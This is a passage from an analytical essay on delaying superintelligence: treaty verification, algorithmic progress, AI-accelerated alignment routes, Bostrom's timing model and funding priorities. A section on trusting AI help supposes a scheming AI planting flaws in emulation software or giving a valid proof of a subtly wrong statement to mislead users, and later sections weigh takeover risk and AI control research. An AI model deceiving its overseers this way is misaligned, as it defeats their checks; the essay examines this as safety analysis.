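| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, in less than nine years someone with 16 legal chips could take a week to train a model that now requires an enormous data centre. Today's frontier models are not superintelligent, so this would not immediately break the treaty. But the same gains would later bring more capable systems within reach of small groups.

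The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because a halt would also slow the gains in algorithms. Companies find and test many improvements by running experiments on very large computers, and some improvements help only at that scale. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If the agreement removed 90% of each year's progress, the yearly gain would fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.1. Over a ten-year halt, better algorithms would then cut the operations needed by a factor of 3 instead of 59,000, and the run would still take more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, far above either threshold.

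The 90% figure is therefore very important, but it's only one person's rough estimate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom another participant quotes, thinks that progress towards human-level AI depends on people who experiment with small models and publish their ideas. He expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of people will be able to build superintelligence. A halt on large training runs would do little to slow these researchers. To slow them, governments would have to restrict what researchers study and publish, as MIRI's draft does.

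New kinds of hardware could cause a similar problem. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue computers, which use physical processes directly instead of simulating them, to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. He thinks they might be a million to ten billion times as efficient as digital ones, though he says this depends on whether companies can scale up laboratory examples. Inspectors looking for Nvidia chips and large electricity bills might then miss them.

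As training gets cheaper, governments can lower the thresholds, but each reduction brings more people under inspection. Alexander thinks that permanently keeping dangerous training beyond the reach of university computers could require authoritarian methods. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the world's dependence on a few chip suppliers a significant source of leverage, but warns that many international forms of restraint would concentrate power.

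### What happens when a deal fails

If Plan A collapsed, the chips built under it could speed up the race that followed. The LessWrong version of Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI could improve itself 25 times as fast as it would have without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, the figure would be about 600 times. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

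A commenter objects that more chips can't speed up everything. If each experiment takes a week and researchers need its result before they can design the next, ten experiments take at least ten weeks, however many chips they have. The figure of 600 is therefore almost certainly too high. Even ten weeks would leave little time to finish a safety programme that was planned to take several more years.

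Plan A's kill switches would stop any chips that no longer received coded "continue" messages from the rival country. Davidson worries about how long it would take to notice a violation. If inspectors needed several days, the burst might be over, or the cheating country might already have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. Restricting chip production would avoid much of this problem, since there would be fewer chips to seize when the deal ended.

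### What companies and governments had agreed to by late 2026

The voluntary delays at leading companies in 2026 lasted weeks. Plan A's slowdown would last about 87 times as long as one of them, Anthropic's six-week postponement.

Company leaders have asked for a longer slowdown than they have promised. In September 2026, Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He has asked for an extra year or two. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Neither man promised a year's delay, and the waiting periods that Amodei later asked Congress to impose would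 be far shorter than a year.

The US government has done less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a form of self-regulation. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies can ignore it without breaking any law, and none of its measures limits how fast they develop AI.

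A few days earlier, Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Any long slowdown would require the two governments to talk, but their agreement to exchange information doesn't limit training or chips. Trump said the same week that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

A halt has more support outside government. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Signing a statement takes very little effort, however, and supporters would still have to persuade governments to accept inspections and large economic losses.

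### Which delays are plausible

A delay of weeks has already happened. A delay of a few months is plausible if the leading company is far enough ahead or the US government helps, and this is roughly how long the experimental route requires.

A slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei wants, would probably need China's cooperation. It might need less cooperation if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Verification would be less demanding than for a longer agreement, because secret projects would have little time to catch up and algorithms would have little time to become more efficient.

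A decade-long slowdown or halt looks technically possible but politically unlikely. Both MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project think inspectors could find enough of the world's chips. Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that governments will do something like what it proposes, and about even odds that the deal would still be in good condition ten years later. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5–10% chance of lasting the full decade. This may be too high, because the second estimate assumes an American government that makes only good decisions.

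The same calculation gives roughly a 1–3% chance of a 26-year halt. Even after governments had signed, the halt would be a reasonable bet only if it were about as durable as the START treaties and progress in algorithms slowed sharply once large training runs stopped. Neither condition is impossible, but enhancement and emulation need both, and they also need governments to agree while hidden chips are still of little use.

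A frightening incident could raise all these odds quickly. Mowshowitz points to the Covid pandemic, when governments ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions in aid, both of which almost nobody would have thought possible in January 2020. He also notes that some of those measures continued for a long time without solving the problem. A crisis might lead governments to sign a treaty, but support for it would have to continue after the fear faded.

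Technical work could help too. If reliable monitoring equipment already existed, governments could act within weeks of a crisis. Today they would have to wait a year or two for it. Cuts in chip production would reduce the number of chips a cheater could hide and the danger if the agreement failed. Researchers could also use any slowdown to measure how quickly the cost of matching older models keeps falling. A halt of several decades would look much more practical if that cost fell by only a tenth a year. If it still fell by two-thirds a year, even a ten-year agreement would need repeated and increasingly intrusive changes to its limits.

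## Whether AI labour can shorten the slow routes

A shorter programme would need a less durable agreement, and AI systems might be able to do much of the research. How much time they would save depends on how much of a route's work consists of thinking:

T = S + C/k

T is the total time in years, and S is the serial time. C is the number of years the thinking would take with today's number of human researchers, and k is how many times faster AI makes the thinking. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the formula.

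| Route | S | C | T at k = 1 | T at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogenetics | 20 | 10 | 30 years | 21 years |
| Emulation | 8 | 20 | 28 years | 10 years |
| Theory | 2 | 30 | 32 years | 5 years |

Without AI, the three programmes would take about equally long. With a tenfold speed-up, theory would take five years, but reprogenetics would still take 21 because the children have to grow up. Even with a hundredfold speed-up, reprogenetics would take 20.1 years, while theory would take 2.3.

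These shorter times start from the year AI can provide the speed-up, which may come shortly before the default date. Suppose such AI arrives in 2029 and superintelligence would by default follow in 2030. A theory programme started in 2029 would end in 2034, requiring four years of delay. Emulation would require nine years of delay and reprogenetics 20, so Plan A's decade would be long enough for theory and emulation but not reprogenetics.

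Starting before 2029 would help most with serial work. If the first enhanced children are born a year earlier, the programme ends a year earlier. But an extra year of human theorising saves only about five weeks, because AI could later do the same thinking in a tenth of the time.

### Mathematics

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up progress much more in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. So k should be especially high in mathematics, the field closest to alignment theory.

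In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. If a typical result would have taken a human mathematician a year, or about 2,000 hours of work, the model produced it more than 600 times as fast.

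Somebody still has to check the results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* reports that 300 results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That total excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI had already withdrawn, less than a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

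Outside mathematicians had mixed opinions of the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

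Experts had more success with the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They worked through it within two weeks, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one calling the implications "staggering".

The 372 problems are only about 9% of those the model tried, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. A theory of alignment depends on particular results, so if AI fails to find some of them, solving other problems won't make up for it. Suppose AI does 24 of the 30 years of thinking in the theory example a hundred times as fast, but can't help with the other six. The programme then takes just over eight years, and k for the thinking as a whole is about 5.

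In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called this "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the weaker result six weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes the argument that AI's earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to suit it, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can solve hard problems people choose for it.

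It is weaker evidence that AI can decide which problems to solve. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two insights from a much simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The Riemann hypothesis has also had an exact statement since 1859, whereas ARC and other alignment theorists are still looking for their central definitions, so a k measured on well-defined problems may be far too high for their work.

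### AI research

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a much smaller speed-up in AI research, with extra help from AI making progress only about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier. AI may have sped up researchers' thinking by considerably more, since they also have to wait for experiments to run. METR is an outside evaluator, but it relied on data Anthropic supplied, so its findings are not fully independent.

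AI can do much better on narrow tasks that can be scored quickly. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, for instance, AI agents reduced faults that the experimenters could measure more than human safety researchers did.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. *Understanding AI* says this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

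If Yudkowsky is right, AI will shorten the slow routes but also bring the default date closer. Suppose superintelligence is four years away and depends on thinking alone. If AI then doubles the speed of thinking in every field, superintelligence would be two years away. Theory would take 17 years instead of 32, so the delay it requires would fall from 28 years to 15. For reprogenetics, the required delay would fall only from 26 years to 23. Governments would also have two fewer years to negotiate any delay.

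### Laboratory biology

In laboratory biology, k varies so much from step to step that a single figure means little. In a study of one cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Even an 80-fold saving would leave a year's work for nearly two million people. AI might eventually do almost all of the correction, which would make an otherwise infeasible map of the human brain's wiring possible.

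Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, however capable the AI that designed the experiment. Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of brain emulation enormously, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

Simulation could replace some experiments. The 2026 memo on emulation estimates that simulating how a connection between neurons changes costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring it in a laboratory. Better algorithms might close that gap, but scientists would still need at least one round of real experiments to confirm the results.

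Reprogenetics would be even harder to speed up with AI labour. AI might work out which chemical marks a cell needs on its DNA, but laboratories would have to test the answer in cells and animals before anyone used it to have a child. And if a genetic change causes an illness at age 30, nobody will see it until the first enhanced children reach that age.

### Emulation in three to five years

In the alignment roadmap written to accompany *AI 2040*, one author guesses that whole brain emulation could arrive within three to five years of "pretty powerful" AI, a far shorter estimate than Schons's. This would take huge amounts of AI labour, potentially trillions of dollars, and perhaps the US government's emergency powers over industry. He has "very low confidence" in the estimate and thinks support on that scale is somewhat unlikely. He considers the project very hard under Plan B, which allows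 one to three years, and almost hopeless under Plan C, which allows months.

The analyst's memo starts from a more extreme assumption. If superintelligence did all the thinking perfectly, some physical steps would still have to follow one another:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out how neurons change as they learn | 3 to 12 months |
| Testing the method on mouse brains | 2 to 4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 to 4 months |
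| Total | 7 to 20 months |

Money can shorten the last step. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and scanning it in three months would take about four times as many. Chemical preparation would still take several weeks, even with unlimited equipment.

These steps suggest that the invented example's eight years of serial time may be too long. With one to two years of serial time, 20 years of thinking and a tenfold speed-up, the formula gives three to four years, which is within the roadmap's range. That agreement is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much thinking is left or how much AI would speed it up.

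The memo's estimate is also of little use to people who want emulated humans to be in charge *before* anyone builds superintelligence. They would have to rely on AI weak enough to control, which would probably take longer and make more mistakes.

### Whether people could trust the help

An AI that does the research has to be capable enough to help and safe enough that people can trust its results. If it had hidden aims, it could build a flaw into the software for a brain emulation, or recommend a genetic change with an effect nobody was checking for. Guarding against this takes the same work as aligning AI by experiment, so a slow route that uses AI labour depends on the experimental route working first.

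Alignment may not have to be fully solved before AI can speed up emulation or enhancement. The roadmap suggests that developers could use AI under tight controls to do safety research, use the results to make AI that isn't scheming, and then use that AI for work on emulation or enhancement. This order makes most sense if preventing scheming is much easier than making AI reliable enough to take over strategic decisions. Emulated people could then make those decisions at closer to AI speed.

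But the roadmap also gives human enhancement as a possible reason to develop AI past the capability level at which a company would normally pause. Enhancement is meant to reduce humanity's dependence on AI, but in that case it would require a more dangerous AI.

People don't have to trust a researcher whose work they can check, and the Riemann proof is the best example. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed within a day that every step was valid. They didn't have to rely on Claude's honesty, because to fool them Claude would have had to find a bug in every checker. Scientists can similarly check an AI's work against measurements, by comparing its wiring map with neurons that people have traced by hand, or by testing a polygenic score on people whose data the AI has never seen.

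A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not be what people wanted proved. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. OpenAI had given the proof to physicists, who published assessments of it. According to Woit's later post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims stated in ordinary language. That check doesn't settle whether those claims amount to what OpenAI had announced.

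A formal proof can also fail to match its explanation. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks it still contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), so the mismatch probably caused only confusion.

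In alignment, a mismatch could be much harder to spot. Woit could compare the Yang–Mills result with a description that mathematicians had written long before, but nobody has written an agreed mathematical version of "this system will not try to take control". An AI that wanted to mislead its users could give them a valid proof of a slightly wrong statement.

Measurements can also miss errors that only show up over time. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might match every recording of the original brain, so scientists would have to run it for months to find the error, which adds serial time. Other parts of the work have no test, such as judging whether a definition of "agent" captures the right idea or whether a moral argument is sound. According to the roadmap, if AI is comparatively bad at conceptual work that is hard to check, it may already be speeding up AI research enormously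 by the time it is good enough to help with that work.

Human checking also takes time that the formula leaves out. If checking takes a tenth as long as the thinking would have taken people, the theory programme takes eight years instead of five, and a faster AI can't remove the extra three. The roadmap predicts that, beyond a certain level of ability, smarter AI wouldn't produce more usable research, because people would have to hold it back until they understood what it had already done.

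A slow route that relies on AI labour also needs a different agreement from one that relies only on people. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so theorists would keep whatever help it gives them. But a halt at that level would give up any speed-up that only more capable systems could provide. To get that speed-up, governments would have to let development continue until AI could do expert research, then stop it before superintelligence. The halt could be much shorter, but it would begin when a secret project needed very little more work to reach superintelligence.

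## How much delay is worth its cost

Even if governments could delay superintelligence for decades, they should not necessarily do so. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out how long people alive today should wait for it if they want to live as long as possible. His answer was often no more than a few years, which surprised some readers because his earlier work had helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction.

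He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but the disease eventually will, so it makes sense to wait for a better surgeon only for a limited time.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. On average they have about 40 years left to live. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone will have the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when

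(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, so the more useful question is when. In the fuller model, safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. Another year's wait makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of the people now alive die before it comes. The best delay in years is

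(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The current death rate, *m*₀, is 1/40 a year, and the rate after a successful launch, *m*₁, is 1/1,400. If the result is negative, people should launch at once.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
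|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom gives 14.3 years for the bottom left case, but the formula gives about 31.4. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and got the same figure as the formula.

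The formula also implies a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. If the chance of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because most of them would die before research made much difference.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, centuries of extra life count for much less, and with a 50% chance of catastrophe that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. When the chance of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, the same changes only move the best delay between about 7 and 11 years. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority would favour an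 earlier launch.

### Hurrying first and pausing late

Bostrom also considers rates of safety progress that change over time. Like Greenblatt and his co-author in their roadmap, he expects safety research to go fastest once very capable AI exists. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the chance of catastrophe falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists but is not yet widely deployed, the chance falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for the next twelve. After that, progress slows again, and waiting longer would not be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. Five years of early research would cut a 50% chance of catastrophe to 39%, and a pause of 1.3 years would then cut it to 20%.

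If developers could choose when AGI arrives as well as how long to pause before launching it, Bostrom advises building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years, even though the chance of catastrophe at launch would be 26%.

Safety tests would let developers launch a system early if it passed and keep working on it if it failed. In a version of the scenario where nobody knows the initial risk, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average chance of catastrophe from 20% to 17%.

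The advice depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes, and nobody has measured how large it would be. The model also puts all the danger from AI at launch. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that a system can do damage while its developers are still testing it, so hurrying towards a very capable system is riskier than the model implies.

Bostrom does not think his figures alone justify any policy, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Development might move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Like Davidson, he fears explosive progress once a pause ends. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since it would end when a rival catches up. An international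 ban could turn into a permanent one, and enforcing it might lead towards totalitarian government.

One commenter replied that many of these are ways for a pause to fail, not arguments against one that works. That is fair, but governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so they have to consider the chance that it fails.

### Counting future generations

In 2003, Bostrom had published a calculation that points the other way. He estimated that if humanity could eventually settle our local supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of that future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth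 a delay of about

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

He added at the time that anyone who counts only existing people would have to give speed much more weight. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about which people count.

The timing formula can show how much this matters. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, individual deaths during the delay matter far less than the chance that humanity won't survive it. If *h* is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, the best delay becomes

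(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*h* + *r*) / *h*]

The next table applies both formulas to a 20% chance of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year. The values of *h* are illustrations.

| Who counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Best delay | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% chance of dying | 8 months | 19% |
| All generations | 1% chance of extinction | 8 years | 9% |
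| All generations | 0.1% chance of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |
| All generations | 0.01% chance of extinction | 51 years | 0.09% |

With no other dangers and a future of a billion years, the best delay would be about 160 years rather than 10 million, because by then research would have removed almost all the risk. Slower research widens the gap between people who count only themselves and people who count everyone. If the chance of catastrophe fell by only 2% a year, those who count only themselves should launch at once, while those who count everyone should wait about 70 years if the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%.

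Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers from humanity's point of view. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Counting future generations therefore rules out most of the gambles in Bostrom's 2026 paper, though it still allows some risk.

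### Other dangers that grow during a delay

Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that dangers other than AI will increase. These include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates, worsening politics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise). For the next five years, he worries about these much less than about AI. But he expects the risk from AI to fall as alignment research continues, and the other risks to rise, until the two are equal. He thinks a delay that lasts beyond that point is too long, and he expects to reach it in decades rather than centuries.

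The table supports his conclusion if the yearly chance of extinction is between about 0.01% and 0.1%. But his stopping point needs a small correction. People should stop waiting when another year adds more danger than it removes, which may happen before or after the two risks are equal. If the risk from AI is 2% and falls by a tenth each year, another year removes 0.2 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only while the other dangers add less than that.

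Most of the dangers on Alexander's list would also probably leave survivors. A nuclear war could kill a large share of the people alive today without ending humanity's future, so it matters more on the person-affecting view. Bostrom makes a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The kind of slowdown also matters, because near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons. Plan A would keep expert-level AI in use for years, so it might increase some of the dangers Alexander wants to escape.

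### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the recommendations in Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that the paper leaves out what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone dying in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The demand for consent applies to long halts too, since many people would die waiting for a cure they might have had.

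In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit likewise objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but said it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom's inequality is not quite that permissive, because it requires the gamble to have at least a 3% chance of success.

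A defender of the paper doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and in one survey, people asked a plain question about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. A critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now. The evidence fits the view that people care most about those already alive but would give up something for later generations.

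People willing to give up a modest share of their life expectancy to make the future safer would accept a much longer delay. The commenter who rebuilt the model supposed that they would give up 10%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would then wait 11 years instead of 8 months and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

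Other replies give reasons to expect less benefit from an early launch. One commenter feared that whoever controlled an aligned AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death, which the model treats as the worst case. Another doubted that billions of people would get the treatments.

Several commenters also asked about ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. If AGI already exists and the chance of catastrophe starts at 80%, this change lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years. This helps the case for Plan A, which expects AI to cure many diseases before superintelligence arrives. If it does, fewer people would die during a wait until 2040 than a constant death rate implies.

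### Which routes each view can accept

Bostrom's formula assumes that safety improves steadily, but a route such as reprogenetics might not improve safety for decades and then improve it greatly. A simpler test is how high the risk of launching now must be to justify a delay that eliminates it. For people alive now, the table uses Bostrom's life expectancies, and for all generations it assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. The delays for reprogenetics assume a default date of 2027.

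| Route | Delay | Risk needed, people alive now | Risk needed, all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a late pause | 6 months | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Plan A, or a ten-year theory programme | 10 years | 21% | 1% |
| Reprogenetics, if all goes well | 25 years | 45% | 2.5% |
| Reprogenetics, if it goes slowly | 65 years | 78% | 6.3% |
| Ethics first | 100 years | 89% | 9.5% |

A short pause for experiments is easy to justify on either view. A ten-year delay is harder to justify if only people alive now count, but Kokotajlo's risk estimates are high enough to support it. He sees a 15% chance of catastrophe even under Plan A, which raises the risk needed to justify the delay from 21% to about 33%, but he puts the risk under current conditions above 50%.

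In most cases, waiting for enhancement, a theory that takes decades, or a long period of ethical reflection is worthwhile only if we give future generations a lot of weight. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for waiting is an exception, because they regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. If the risk is 95%, even someone who cares only about people alive now should prefer a 65-year wait, provided that the wait removes the risk and the halt lasts. If the risk is 20%, the same person should reject even a 25-year wait, while someone who counts all generations could accept either.

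## Which routes to fund

A funder who thinks a slow route would be worth the wait still has to ask whether anyone will wait. The simplest rule multiplies two numbers:

value of a grant = chance that the route gets the years it needs × how much the grant improves the outcome if it does

Suppose the experimental route has a 60% chance of getting the few months it needs, and enhancement has a 2% chance of getting a 26-year halt, the middle of the 1–3% range estimated earlier. To have the same expected value, a grant for enhancement must then do 30 times as much good as one for experiments if each route gets enough time. Slow routes could still meet that standard, because a field with very little funding may have cheap opportunities that a well-funded one has used up. A grant can also raise a route's chance of having enough time, by starting the work sooner or by making a halt more likely.

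### The case for the fast routes

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, under which a company spends at most a few months on safety. He bases this on how likely he thinks each plan is and how much risk he thinks it carries. He also stresses the importance of company staff and leaders, who would have to carry out both plans.

Under this rule, the best plan to fund can be one with a high takeover risk. Takeover risk is lowest under Plan A, but governments that had agreed to it would already be paying for much safety research, so a donor's money would add little. Suppose a grant lowers takeover risk by 1 percentage point under Plan D and by 0.2 points under Plan A. If Plan D is also ten times as likely as Plan A, it contributes 50 times as much to the grant's expected reduction in takeover risk.

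*Ten people on the inside*, a post from Redwood Research, describes work that suits Plan D. A few worried employees can adopt only safety measures that need few resources, so outside researchers can help by developing such measures in advance. The post gives this as an important reason for Redwood's research on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. It also suggests that a responsible company that has fallen behind should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leading company could use.

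Greenblatt's estimates also give a reason to fund efforts to build political will. He originally put takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and has since raised the Plan A figure to roughly 19%. With the newer figure, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely would lower takeover risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. That would be a large effect for one campaign, but it is much harder to tell whether a campaign worked than whether an experiment did.

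### The case for the slow routes

Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of reprogenetics, thinks this way of reasoning has left enhancement with far too little money. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on speeding up human enhancement. Each donor who decides that AI safety matters more than enhancement will sensibly give everything to it. But donors rarely check what others have funded, so a field that deserves a twentieth of the money may get almost none.

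His second argument is that donors should plan for the worlds in which they can succeed, just as a losing card player plays as if a card that could still win the hand will come. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone can solve alignment in five years. If powerful AI is that close, he sees few ways for money to help, so he gives more weight to worlds with more time.

Whether to fund work for worlds with little time depends on how hard alignment is. If a few months of good experiments might be enough, a donor can help most in those worlds. If alignment is as hard as Benson-Tilsen thinks, most of the money spent on them will go to attempts that fail.

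Benson-Tilsen agrees that stopping AI progress is a top priority. But he argues that if there is only one lasting solution, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

Some readers were unconvinced. One commenter on *New cause area* would give enhancement part of the money as a hedge, but would prioritize safe AI and then use it to develop enhancement faster. Another said that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, could raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen called that fantastic if true, but he mainly wants more people of exceptional ability. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* had researched enhancement for several years, then moved to alignment because there didn't seem to be nearly enough time for even one generation of enhanced children.

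### What ten years are worth

Benson-Tilsen answers the complaint about time with a calculation. Suppose that AI has the same chance *h* of causing a catastrophe each year until a lasting solution is ready. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so having the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of survival by

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain from finishing ten years sooner |
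|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

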